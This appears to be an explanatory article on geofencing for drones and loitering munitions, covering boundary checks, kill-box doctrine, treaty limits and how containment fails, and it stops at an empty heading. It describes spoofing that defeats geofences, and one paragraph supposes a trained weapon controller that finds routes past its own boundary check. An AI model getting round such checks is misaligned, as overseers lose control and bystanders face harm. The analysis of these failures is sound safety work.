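# Geofencing of drones and loitering munitions, and how it is defeated

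## What it means to confine a drone or weapon to an area

A geofence is a geographic boundary, defined only in software, that triggers a warning, a refusal to proceed or a manoeuvre when a vehicle reaches it. The drone repeatedly computes its position, compares it with boundary coordinates stored in its memory, and reacts when it gets too close. Makers of civilian drones use geofences to keep their products away from airports, prisons and power plants.

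Armed forces want similar limits on weapons, some of which can now pick their own targets. The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to give confidence that these weapons will complete their attacks within a timeframe and geographic area that fit the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or seek further input from an operator. The earlier version of the directive limited only time, as Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out. The wording may change again, since President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

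### The basic terms

A vehicle must stay inside a keep-in area and outside a keep-out area. The no-fly zones of DJI, the Chinese drone maker, were keep-out areas. An operator can combine the two, for instance by confining a drone to a farm but keeping it away from the farmhouse. The boundary is usually a circle or a polygon, often with a floor and a ceiling. The response to reaching the boundary varies. *Geofences*, a page in the manual of the drone manufacturer DeltaQuad, lists options ranging from no action, through a warning and circling on the spot, to an automatic flight home.

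A loitering munition flies over an area, searches or waits for a target, and destroys itself in striking it. A gunner more or less fixes an artillery shell's point of impact when firing it, but a loitering munition may fly for a long time before its target is chosen, so the area it can roam matters more. In many models an operator watches video and chooses the target, while others can attack without an operator choosing it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) traces this capacity back to the Israeli Harpy, which could find and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s.

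Most drones find their position by satellite navigation, in which a receiver times the signals from several satellites and computes its position from them. GPS is the American system, and Russia, China and the European Union run their own. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, which makes them vulnerable to jamming and spoofing. Jamming overwhelms the signals with radio noise, so the receiver cannot compute a position. Spoofing replaces them with fake signals, so the receiver computes a false position. This difference matters for a geofence because a false position may look normal, while a missing one is easy to notice. Inertial navigation, which estimates position from measured acceleration and rotation, needs no outside signal, but its error grows over time.

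Firmware is the software stored in a drone that runs its flight controller and other parts. It usually includes the geofence. Arming is the step after which a warhead can detonate. In drone manuals, including DeltaQuad's, "arming" also means readying a drone for take-off, which has nothing to do with explosives.

### What a location limit needs

Suppose a commander approves attacks for two hours in a six-by-four-kilometre rectangle on the north bank of a river. A formal version of this is a kill box, an area that armed forces open to attack for a set time. A town lies on the south bank, and a crew 15 kilometres further south launches a loitering munition towards the rectangle. To stay within its limit, the munition needs five things: a correct boundary, an accurate position, a working check of the position against the boundary, a working response to that check, and protection of all four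 from alteration.

The boundary comes first because every later step relies on it being correct. If someone enters the southern corners with a mistake in the second decimal place of the latitude, the line shifts by at least a kilometre, and part of the town may now lie inside the approved area. The munition will then stay within the wrong boundary. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes how a civilian no-fly zone larger than the real site blocks legitimate flights, while a smaller one lets drones into the site. For a keep-in area the danger is reversed, because an oversized boundary exposes people who should be outside it. A boundary entered correctly can also become outdated, for example if friendly troops cross the river in the second hour and the commander would no longer approve the same area.

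Even a perfect boundary restricts only where a drone or weapon can operate. Just Security's article describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt single tanks nearby, even if they stay inside a bounded area.

The munition also needs an accurate position. An error of 50 metres matters much more at the riverbank than in the middle of the rectangle, and such errors can occur without enemy interference. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center explain that satellite signals weaken, reflect off surfaces and disappear behind obstacles, and that small drones tend to carry cheap receivers without the protections found on larger aircraft. They concluded that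 satellite navigation alone cannot guarantee the accuracy that containment needs.

The system must also compare the aircraft's position with the boundary frequently throughout the flight. At 30 metres per second, an aircraft travels 60 metres between checks two seconds apart. It is worse if the checks stop entirely, and the usual design makes that more likely. *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System* (Stevens and Atkins, 2016) starts from the objection that ordinary geofences run inside the autopilot and share its hardware and software. If the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too, just when the aircraft is most likely to stray.

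If the check runs and detects the southern edge ahead, the system must respond early enough to keep the aircraft inside. A winged munition cannot stop in the air, so it needs room to turn. Dill and colleagues built this margin into Safeguard, a prototype geofence that runs on its own hardware. Safeguard cuts power to the motors at an inner line, set back from the true limit by the greatest distance the drone could still travel without power. A warning line further in gives the drone a chance to turn before it reaches that point.

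Manufacturers do not always achieve this. DeltaQuad warns that in some flight modes its aircraft will cross the boundary by a small distance, because the system takes time to confirm the breach. It also warns that an aircraft returning home automatically flies in a straight line, even through keep-out areas. That second problem would be serious for the imaginary munition, because the straight path back to the crew passes over the town.

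The last requirement is protection from alteration. It covers the other four because an attacker needs to defeat only one of them, for example by redrawing the boundary or disabling the response. The civilian and military literatures differ somewhat on this requirement. Dill and colleagues list nine criteria for a reliable geofence, which closely match the requirements for the boundary, the position, the check and the response. They include valid and timely boundary data, detection of a breach before it happens, and attention to every outside system on which the geofence depends. The list barely addresses deliberate removal, though it does call for proof that nobody has altered the boundary data since its origin. That seems reasonable for operators who want their own geofence to work. The Department of Defense, which must consider capture and sabotage, explicitly asks for "anti-tamper mechanisms".

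### Four ways the limit can fail

The same breach can have very different causes, and a defence against one cause may do nothing about another.

Malfunction and human error are the causes that aviation engineers know best. A munition can end up over a town without anyone intending it because a sensor failed or a tired planner mistyped a corner of the boundary. The usual remedies are to test the software, check the data twice, and put the geofence on separate hardware so that one fault cannot disable everything. These work well because faults are not deliberate attempts to exploit conditions that nobody tested.

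An owner who wants to remove the limit will look for a way to do it, and has physical access to the machine, as much time as the job takes, and often a good reason. A farmer, for example, may have a field beside an airport and permission to fly there. In an army, the owner is the force itself, and a unit whose munitions turn back 200 metres short of an enemy it can see will soon want the limit moved or removed. A spare sensor does not stop such an owner, who can disable both sensors. Protecting the firmware helps, because the drone then rejects software its maker did not approve. But this gives the maker control, and an army that makes or commissions its own weapons can approve any software it likes.

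The Department of Defense's directive shows this gap. Its definition of "failure" includes human error, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys, and it separately calls for designs that account for interference by "unauthorized parties". Neither provision covers a commander who has the authority to loosen a limit. The department handles its own changes through procedure. An autonomous weapon subject to senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms or intended operating environment change substantially, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

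Procedures can restrain a weapon, but they work differently from technical mechanisms. Just Security illustrates this for target selection with the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A location limit can likewise be partly or wholly an order to the crew, which a new order can lift without any change to the software.

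An outside enemy can also defeat the boundary without touching the weapon, by falsifying its position. If spoofing shifts the munition's computed position three kilometres north, the munition can be over the town while its receiver reports a point well inside the rectangle. Tamper protection detects nothing, because the boundary is correct, the check runs on time, and the firmware is exactly what the maker installed. The useful defence is a second source of position that the enemy cannot falsify by the same means, together with a rule for what to do when the two disagree. A second source does not protect against a mistyped corner or an owner who disconnects it.

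That leaves the weapon's own controlling software, which plans the route and, in an autonomous weapon, selects the target. It may head for the boundary because of an ordinary bug. The harder case is a controller that does so while working as it was trained to. If training rewarded it for finding vehicles and barely penalised it for crossing a boundary, and most of the vehicles are on the road through the town, it would repeatedly try to cross the southern edge. A random fault may never hit a weak spot in the geofence, but a capable planner searching for routes to its targets could find one without any designer or enemy intending it. It is hard to say how often this would happen in a real weapon, and it depends on whether the controller can influence the geofence check at all.

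The standard answer is to keep the system that enforces the boundary separate from the one that flies the aircraft. Dill and colleagues use what they call a simplex architecture, in which a system simple enough to verify thoroughly constrains a complex one that nobody can verify to the same standard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies a similar idea to a test aircraft controlled by a neural network, with a geofence among the automatic checks around it. A separate monitor hands the aircraft to a human safety pilot if it leaves a set range of flight conditions. A loitering munition has no safety pilot, so the simple system must have the authority to act by itself, and the complex one must have no way to overrule or rewrite it. This separation protects well against bad controllers and frozen autopilots, but it does very little against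 spoofing if both systems use the same satellite receiver.

### Limiting flight and limiting arming

An ordinary geofence limits where a vehicle flies. A weapon's geofence can instead limit where its warhead can become dangerous. With location-bound arming, the warhead can arm only while the weapon's computed position is inside an approved area. The munition may still drift, turn late or take a poor route home, but the warhead stays inert as long as the computed position is outside the area.

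The US directive is closer to a limit on arming than to a limit on flight. It applies the geographic limit to "engagements", so on a plain reading a weapon could fly far outside the area and still comply if it attacked only inside. This is practical, because a weapon has to travel to the area. The imaginary munition starts 15 kilometres south of the town, so a keep-in area would have to include a corridor from the launch site or take effect only on arrival. A limit on arming needs neither, and it keeps the weapon unarmed on the approach, when it passes over people whom nobody has approved as targets.

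The two limits also work differently when the munition loses track of its position. A munition in flight has no neutral option, because whether it circles, glides, heads for home or drops, it may end up somewhere it cannot identify. A warhead can remain unarmed, but this lets an enemy with a jammer turn a whole salvo into duds. Armies will be reluctant to accept that, which gives them a strong reason to ask for an override.

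An unarmed munition can still hurt someone because it has mass and speed, and it may leave an intact explosive charge in a street or field. Dill and colleagues include a related danger in their criteria for civilian drones, which is that high-energy parts may fly beyond the boundary even if the aircraft stays inside it. A limit on arming therefore reduces the harm from a breach but does little to prevent one.

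An arming limit also depends on computed position. In the spoofing example, the munition is over the town but its receiver reports a point inside the rectangle, so a flight limit would not turn it back and an arming limit would let the warhead arm. A designer can install both limits in one weapon, and the arming limit is then a backup if the weapon turns late or its autopilot is faulty. But if both limits take their position from the same receiver, a single false signal defeats both.

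## How armed forces and treaties limit attacks to an approved area

Armed forces approved attacks across rectangles of ground long before weapons could search them unaided. US forces have used kill boxes since the 1991 Gulf War to coordinate aircraft and artillery, which often fire into the same ground. Without a prior arrangement, a pilot who spots a column of enemy trucks must get permission from the headquarters responsible for that ground before attacking. A kill box gives that permission in advance for a whole block of space.

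### How a kill box works

The Air Land Sea Application Center, a US military body that writes procedures for all the services, produced the first shared kill-box manual in 2005, using lessons from the invasion of Iraq. The manual moved towards treating the kill box as a fire support coordination measure, a line or area on the map that sets where units may fire and whom they must ask first. It also introduced two colour-coded types, blue and purple. Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith (2008), in *Kill Box Update*, conceded that attempts to refine the procedures may have caused confusion within the services.

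The current edition of the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022) has restricted distribution. Public knowledge of these procedures therefore comes mostly from older editions and from JP 3-09, the joint manual on fire support, whose last publicly known edition dates from 2019. Details may have changed since.

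In that public doctrine, the commander receiving the fire support sets up the box after consulting the other affected commands. On land this is usually the senior ground commander or a staff officer acting for them. Planners normally take the outline from a worldwide grid, though they can also use coordinates, a radius around a point or terrain features. The smallest standard square in the grid spans five minutes of latitude and longitude, or a little over nine kilometres from north to south. The imaginary rectangle on the north bank of the river is smaller than that, so a headquarters that opened one standard square to cover it could easily include the town on the south bank.

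A kill box's colour determines who may fire and at what height. In a blue kill box, aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination, and the airspace reserved for them reaches from the surface to a ceiling, which keeps friendly shells out of their way. A purple kill box also lets artillery and rockets fire into it, so planners have to keep the aircraft clear of that fire, for example by setting a minimum altitude. A loitering munition fits neither type neatly because a ground unit often launches it, but it circles like an aircraft.

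Each box has a start time and an end time. Headquarters can cancel it early, for instance if friendly troops are advancing faster than planned, but this only works if word reaches everyone who might fire, including crews already in the air. Pilots can get the message by radio and turn back, but a munition that has lost its link to the operator cannot receive it and can apply only the end time it had at launch.

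The box can contain smaller restricted areas, which take priority over it. Nobody may fire into a no-fire area unless the headquarters that set it up approves a specific mission, or a force under attack from inside the area has to defend itself. A restrictive fire area permits fire only within stated conditions, such as a ban on certain munitions, and anything beyond them needs coordination. If the standard square included the town, the planners would put a no-fire area over the town. A pilot would see this as one more shape on the map, but for a munition, someone would have to load both the keep-in area and the keep-out area inside it.

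Crews attacking inside a kill box must still identify their targets and follow the rules of engagement, which are the orders stating when and against whom they may use force. The box removes the need for headquarters to consult each other, but a person in a cockpit or at a video screen still decides that a particular vehicle is hostile. If the weapon makes that decision instead, the commander's approval of the area may be the last human decision before the strike. The box would then have a much larger role in controlling attacks than its designers intended.

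### Weapons that search an area themselves

Israel's Harpy was an early loitering munition. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it flies around searching for radar transmissions. When it detects a radar that matches its stored descriptions, it dives onto it. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* explains that the person who launches a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and period, and the Harpy selects which one.

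The Harpy's basic behaviour is well established, and several countries have bought it, including India, Turkey and China. Figures for its endurance and accuracy come largely from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, which has advertised up to about nine hours of flight for a newer version. Scharre's account gives roughly two and a half hours for the original. Anyone relying on the search area as a safeguard would need to know how the Harpy checks the edge of that area, how far it can stray past the edge, and how often it has attacked the wrong transmitter, but there is little public information on these points.

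Military air-defence radars suit this approach unusually well because they emit a distinctive signal, civilians rarely own them, and they are lawful targets almost wherever they stand. But the signal gives no information about the radar's surroundings, so the seeker cannot distinguish a radar on a hilltop from the same radar parked beside a clinic.

The British Brimstone missile applies the idea to attacks on vehicles. An aircraft launches it, and a small radar in its nose compares the shapes ahead with those of armoured vehicles. According to public descriptions of the original version, which the European company MBDA made, the crew could program the missile to start looking only after a certain point, so that it passed safely over friendly troops, and to accept targets only inside a set area. If it found none there, it would destroy itself. These descriptions cover the design and closely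 follow what MBDA and the Royal Air Force have published. No public test data show how reliably the missile ignores a tank-shaped object just outside the area.

In Afghanistan, where insurgents lived among civilians, the Royal Air Force's rules of engagement required crews to identify each target, which the radar-only Brimstone missile could not guarantee. Britain therefore bought a version that can also follow a laser spot, which lets the crew point at one vehicle. The air force did fire a salvo of the radar-guided version in September 2011, at a group of armoured vehicles near Sebha in the Libyan desert. In that empty area, it accepted specifying only an area and a type of target.

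In the 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could fly beyond the horizon and search a patch of sea for Soviet warships. The missile was slow and took many minutes to reach a distant search area. By then the warship might have left the area and a merchant ship might have entered it. The navy never fired the missile in combat and withdrew it in the early 1990s.

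### What the US directive requires

The best-known official rule on such weapons, the US Department of Defense directive, ties the area and time frame of an attack to the commander's intentions but sets no maximum for either. A commander can therefore comply with the wording whether he intends the weapon to search a small area for two hours or a whole province for a day.

The Department of Defense also wants testing to give confidence that weapons will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Together, the two provisions imply that a location limit should hold up under jamming and spoofing, and that testing on a range without such interference would not be enough. The directive does not specify a method, so a geofence, a fuel limit, a timer or a supervising operator could each help enforce the limit.

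A weapon that cannot comply is supposed to break off or request input from an operator, but both are difficult. A weapon with a false position cannot detect that it should break off, and requesting input requires a working link. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the main attraction of these weapons is that they could operate where communications are poor or an enemy has cut them off. In those places the weapon cannot reach an operator, so it has to be able to stop by itself.

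Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions depend partly on where the weapon is used. A weapon that defends a staffed base or a crewed ship against a sudden attack needs no senior review if operators supervise it and it attacks only objects, not people. The people responsible for such a weapon are usually close enough to see much of what it is shooting at, unlike those responsible for a munition searching the far side of a river.

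The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. In the definition that the Congressional Research Service quotes, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. Suppose the commander in the river example orders an attack on "the tanks in the rectangle". If that phrase counts as selecting a specific group, the munition is semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. The case for counting it is fairly strong if the commander has seen eleven tanks on video and means those eleven. But if the order covers whatever tanks turn up during the next two hours, the operator has described a category and left the selection to the weapon. A lenient reading would treat approving an area as selecting targets, and people applying the directive in a hurry would have reason to prefer it.

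The directive also leaves out mines. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, a review of the 2023 text by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, pointed out that it binds only the Department of Defense. The two groups found that the text closely follows the 2012 version.

It is uncertain whether the 2023 wording still applies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, ordered the department to rewrite it within 90 days, by September 3, and requires a review every year afterwards. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security called for tighter definitions, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The department could have changed the wording without announcing it publicly. The law requires it to notify the defence committees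 of Congress of any change within 30 days, but that notice may not be made public.

The memorandum does not mention limits on the area or duration of attacks, but it does settle who should control any limit built into software. The White House ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures a few months earlier against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Under these rules, a maker could still deliver a weapon with a geofence, but it could hardly keep sole control of that geofence.

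What regulators count as a weapon may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone that carries the explosive. If one program assigns targets to 200 drones, a boundary stored on each drone restrains only that drone, and the program may go on proposing targets outside the boundary. A reviewer would have to ask whether the area limit also applies to the targets the program selects.

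### Limits on area and time in treaties and UN talks

International law already has one strict rule that combines limits on area and time, and it covers the mines that the US directive excludes. The rule is in the 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. An army that lays anti-personnel mines without a self-destruct mechanism must mark the perimeter, monitor it, and fence it or otherwise keep civilians out. Mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must have a self-destruct mechanism that destroys at least nine in ten within 30 days, and a backup that leaves no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days.

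A mine is a crude autonomous weapon because it strikes whatever triggers it, without anyone choosing the victim. It stays where its users put it, but the protocol still requires a fence or an expiry date because a civilian will eventually walk into the area. Russia, the United States and Israel have all accepted this protocol, so they have already agreed to binding limits on area and duration for one type of weapon.

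Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats several clearly separate military targets in a town or similar area as one. The protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party, though the United States accepts much of this as customary law. Britain and several other states declared when they joined that a specific area of land, such as a mountain pass that an enemy needs, can itself be a military objective. This allows attacks to deny the enemy the pass, but does not make every person or vehicle in it a lawful target.

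The International Committee of the Red Cross drew on this law in its May 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and stressed that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed a combination of limits. States would restrict the types of target, for instance to objects that are military by nature, and restrict how long, over what area and at what scale a weapon operates. They would also allow the weapons to be used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and require supervision by people who can step in and switch them off.

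A limit on scale, such as a cap on the number of strikes, would address a problem that a geofence cannot. Even within a small rectangle approved for two hours, a commander can judge one munition that strikes once much more easily than 50 that strike 50 times. By the fiftieth strike, the first 49 have changed the surroundings, with wounded people, rescuers and burning vehicles in the area.

Area and time limits are among the less controversial parts of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. States began the talks in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Even so, it agreed in its 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The Red Cross wanted a legal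 obligation, but the group agreed only on a recommendation, which leaves each state to judge when limits are necessary.

States at the Geneva conference that ended on November 21, 2026 argued mainly over whether new rules should be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). The states agreed to develop new rules within two years but left the rules' legal status open. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Associated Press, emphasized the lack of any firm commitment. The decision sets a deadline for a text but does not yet oblige any army to confine a weapon to an area.

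### Whether approving an area means approving the targets

The argument that area limits preserve human judgement starts from the US view of what that judgement requires. As the Congressional Research Service explains it, people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not control it manually. The commander in the river example has made all of these decisions, knowing that an enemy battalion holds the north bank, that the farms there are empty and that the only bridge is down. They have picked a munition that reacts to armoured vehicles and allowed it two hours. On this view, choosing which tank it hits matters little morally, because every tank there is a lawful target.

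Commanders have always directed some attacks at an area rather than at individual targets. An artillery battery that shells a wood, for example, does not choose individual soldiers. A munition that finds a tank and hits it may do far less damage than a barrage across the same ground. The US government similarly argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This is a serious argument, but the munition compares less well with a drone whose operator watches the tank for ten minutes and notices a family sheltering behind it.

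The commander's knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they give approval. Families may return to the farms in the first hour to fetch animals. A crew may climb out of its tank and surrender, which gives them legal protection, but the munition still detects a tank. Even a correct hit on a military vehicle can be unlawful if a bus has pulled up beside it and the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. That last judgement concerns one vehicle in one place at one moment, but a commander approving attacks across 24 square kilometres can only make it on average.

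The longer an approval lasts, the more likely it is that a civilian vehicle will enter the approved rectangle. Suppose such vehicles arrive at random, one every four hours on average. The chance that at least one enters during an approval of T hours is then 1 − e^(−T/4), which is about 6% for 15 minutes, 39% for two hours and 89% for nine hours. Enlarging the area has much the same effect, because it raises the rate of arrivals. The chance that the munition harms a civilian is lower, because it would have to misidentify the vehicle as a target or strike something next to it. Real arrivals are less random than the formula assumes. People flee in groups, along the few roads still open, and often because of the attack itself.

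Defenders of area approval reply first that every weapon with a long flight has this problem. A cruise missile aimed at a bunker may fly for an hour, and a school group could arrive in the meantime. That is true, but a commander approving a search area has to know more than one approving a fixed aim point. Instead of studying one building and its neighbours, they have to know the surroundings of every spot where a target might appear, and be right about all of them for the entire period.

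Armed forces can also keep watching the area after approving an attack. If a surveillance drone shows civilians entering, someone cancels the approval and the munition turns away. This is probably the best method where it works, and it is close to ordinary supervision. But it requires live surveillance and a link that the enemy has not jammed, and armies most want autonomous munitions for places where they expect to have neither. Without a link, the realistic substitute is a shorter approval, based on how long the commander's information will stay reliable. If the commander can vouch for the area for only the next 20 minutes, the approval would expire then, even if the munition could circle for nine hours.

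A weapon that responds only to air-defence radars is much less likely to mistake a civilian object for a target than one that responds to trucks or people. Limiting the type of target does not protect bystanders, so the Red Cross would combine it with a requirement that civilians be absent. Together, the two limits come close to resolving the concern about civilian harm in open sea or empty desert. They do not resolve it in a farming district, where a commander who wants to use the weapon has to show why the area will stay empty of civilians.

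Treating an approved area as a single attack also carries a less obvious risk. The law requires people to make judgements about each attack, but no treaty limits how large or long one attack may be. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, warned in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that states could stretch the concept of an attack until a single human decision covers many separate uses of force. A commander could then complete every formal step by making one judgement in the morning that covers a whole district for the whole day. The 1977 protocol's rule against merging separate targets prevents this in towns, at least for bombardment, but is much less useful for targets scattered across open country.

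On balance, approving an area can replace approving each target only if the commander has good reason to believe that, until the approval expires, anything there that the weapon would recognise as a target will be lawful to attack, in surroundings that make the strike acceptable. A radar on an empty hilltop may meet that condition for hours. Tanks beside a river may meet it for 20 minutes, or until somebody repairs a nearby bridge and refugees can cross. A geofence can keep the munition inside the approved area, but it does not prevent a strike there after refugees arrive and the condition no longer holds.

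## How a drone checks its position against a boundary

A drone has to compare its current position with the stored boundary and predict where it will be in the next few seconds, so that it can respond before it crosses. The geometry is simple enough to do by hand, but it is harder to leave enough room for the response and to keep the check running when another part of the drone has failed.

### Testing whether a point is inside

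The software stores a polygon as an ordered list of corners. It typically converts latitude and longitude into metres before testing a point, because a degree of longitude covers less ground farther from the equator.

A common test, ray casting, draws a line from the drone in a fixed direction and counts the boundary edges it crosses. Each crossing takes the line from inside to outside or back, and the line must end up outside because the area is finite. The drone is therefore inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

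Positions in the six-by-four-kilometre rectangle on the north bank of the river can be given as kilometres east and north of its south-west corner. If friendly troops advance from the north, the commander might cut a V-shaped wedge out of the area to protect them, leaving corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 4), (3, 1) and (0, 4). To check munitions at (1, 2) and (3, 2), the software draws a line due east from each.

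| Edge | Where it meets the line 2 km north | Crossing for (1, 2)? | Crossing for (3, 2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (6, 0) | Nowhere | No | No |
| (6, 0) to (6, 4) | 6 km east | Yes | Yes |
| (6, 4) to (3, 1) | 4 km east | Yes | Yes |
| (3, 1) to (0, 4) | 2 km east | Yes | No |
| (0, 4) to (0, 0) | 0 km east | No | No |
| Total | | 3, so inside | 2, so outside |

For an edge with ends (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the meeting point is at x = x₁ + (y − y₁)(x₂ − x₁)/(y₂ − y₁), where y is the munition's distance north. For the edge from (6, 4) to (3, 1), this gives x = 6 + (−2)(−3)/(−3) = 4. The munition at (3, 2) is inside the original rectangle but is now over the friendly troops, and the test correctly places it outside.

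The method can go wrong when the line passes exactly through a corner. From (1, 1), the line due east runs through the tip of the wedge at (3, 1). A program that counts the tip as one crossing and then adds the eastern edge gets two and wrongly reports that the munition is outside. The usual fix is to count an edge only if one end is north of the line and the other is on or south of it. Both sloping edges of the wedge then count, so the total is three and the program correctly reports that the munition is inside.

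Ordinary testing can easily miss such a mistake, because a drone rarely lines up exactly with a corner. In *SAFEGUARD*, a progress report on NASA's prototype geofence, Young, Dill and colleagues described how writing the algorithms in a formal proof system exposed awkward shapes of this kind. The geofence also runs a second test, which computes a winding number. If someone walked once around the boundary, an observer turning to watch from the drone's position would make a full turn if the drone were inside, but would turn one way and then back if it were outside. Using both methods protects against a mistake in either, but not against a wrong position or a wrong list of corners, because both methods rely on the same data.

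The height test compares the aircraft's height with a limit, so the result depends on where the software measures height from. DeltaQuad measures it from the take-off point, not from the ground below the aircraft. With a 120-metre ceiling, an aircraft launched from a valley floor can fly only 20 metres above a 100-metre hill. If it takes off from the top of that hill, it can fly 220 metres above the valley floor.

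### Leaving room to stop or turn

How far inside the boundary a drone has to respond depends on its speed, its reaction time and how sharply it can brake or turn.

A multirotor can brake to a hover. Its margin is the distance it flies before braking starts, plus the braking distance, plus the possible error in its position. With speed v, delay t, deceleration a and position error e:

margin = vt + v²/(2a) + e

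The braking term is the stopping time, v/a, multiplied by the average speed while braking, v/2. A multirotor flying at 20 metres per second, with a delay of one second, braking of 5 m/s² and a position error of 5 metres, needs 20 + 40 + 5 = 65 metres. At 40 metres per second it needs 40 + 160 + 5 = 205 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A one-second delay is realistic for cheap equipment. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (Azeem, Tareen and Ullah, 2026) reports a total delay of 1,033 milliseconds for a small geofencing system. The system spent 1,000 of these waiting for its GPS receiver, which updated once a second, and only three checking the boundary. A receiver that updated ten times a second would cut the total delay to about 0.13 seconds and the multirotor's margin from 65 metres to about 48.

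A winged aircraft has to turn instead of braking. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the vertical part of the lift, L cos φ, supports the weight mg. The horizontal part, L sin φ, supplies the force mv²/r that bends the path into a circle of radius r. Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan φ = v²/(gr), so:

r = v²/(g tan φ)

An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second and banked at 30 degrees turns with a radius of about 440 metres. If it is heading straight at the boundary when it starts to turn, it gets that much closer before it is flying parallel to it. A one-second delay and a 5-metre position error increase the margin it needs to about 495 metres, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank.

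A fixed 500-metre strip along every side of the original river rectangle would leave only 15 of its 24 square kilometres. Software can recover much of the lost area by calculating the margin from the aircraft's actual speed and heading, because an aircraft flying parallel to the edge needs far less room than one flying towards it. *SAFEGUARD*, an early paper by Dill, Young and Hayhurst on the NASA prototype, describes this approach. Safeguard recalculates its inner lines during flight from the drone's position, velocity and attitude, and from stored figures such as mass and drag.

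Safeguard bases its margin on how far the drone could travel after losing power, which can exceed its braking distance. A multirotor that loses power at a height of 120 metres while moving at 20 metres per second takes about five seconds to fall, and could travel nearly 100 metres if air resistance did not slow it. Winged aircraft are harder to contain because they glide. With a glide ratio of ten to one, an aircraft that loses power at 400 metres can travel four kilometres, the full depth of the river rectangle. For such aircraft, Dill, Young and Hayhurst proposed forcing the control surfaces into positions that bring them down quickly.

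Wind makes all these distances less certain. Young and colleagues were considering whether to assume stronger wind than forecast and forbid take-off above a set wind speed. They also acknowledged that their estimates of how far a falling drone travels needed testing on more types of aircraft.

### Choosing a response

Warning a human pilot uses up more of the margin than an automatic manoeuvre, because the message has to reach the pilot, who then has to understand it and act. Stopping suits multirotors, and DJI's could hover at the edge of a no-fly zone. Turning back works for any aircraft that still responds to its autopilot and has a clear path. Landing or cutting power is still possible when the autopilot no longer responds, but the drone then comes down near where it is.

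A geofence's automatic response can cause an accident if it surprises the pilot. On June 27, 2023, a Malloy T150, a British drone, crossed its geofence near Lincoln while a pilot was flying it manually. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the drone switched to an automated mode, and the pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual. With the throttle that low, the pilot lost control, and the drone hit the ground and was damaged beyond repair. The geofence had detected the breach and responded as designed.

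The operator has since stopped using the manual mode and standardised what its ground-station operators and pilots say to each other. It also now considers what size of geofence suits each flight, according to *Loss of control following geofence breach*, from the British aviation safety charity CHIRP. Size matters because a geofence drawn too tightly around the planned route triggers its response during ordinary flying, when the pilot least expects it.

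The software also needs a default for when it cannot determine whether the drone is within its limits. Safeguard's two outputs start in a "violation" state and change only after it confirms that the drone complies with every limit, so a drone without a position cannot take off. Assuming compliance by default would be dangerous, because a drone with a dead receiver would never report a breach. DeltaQuad also prevents its aircraft from starting up for take-off outside a keep-in area or inside a keep-out area.

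### When containment fails without an attacker

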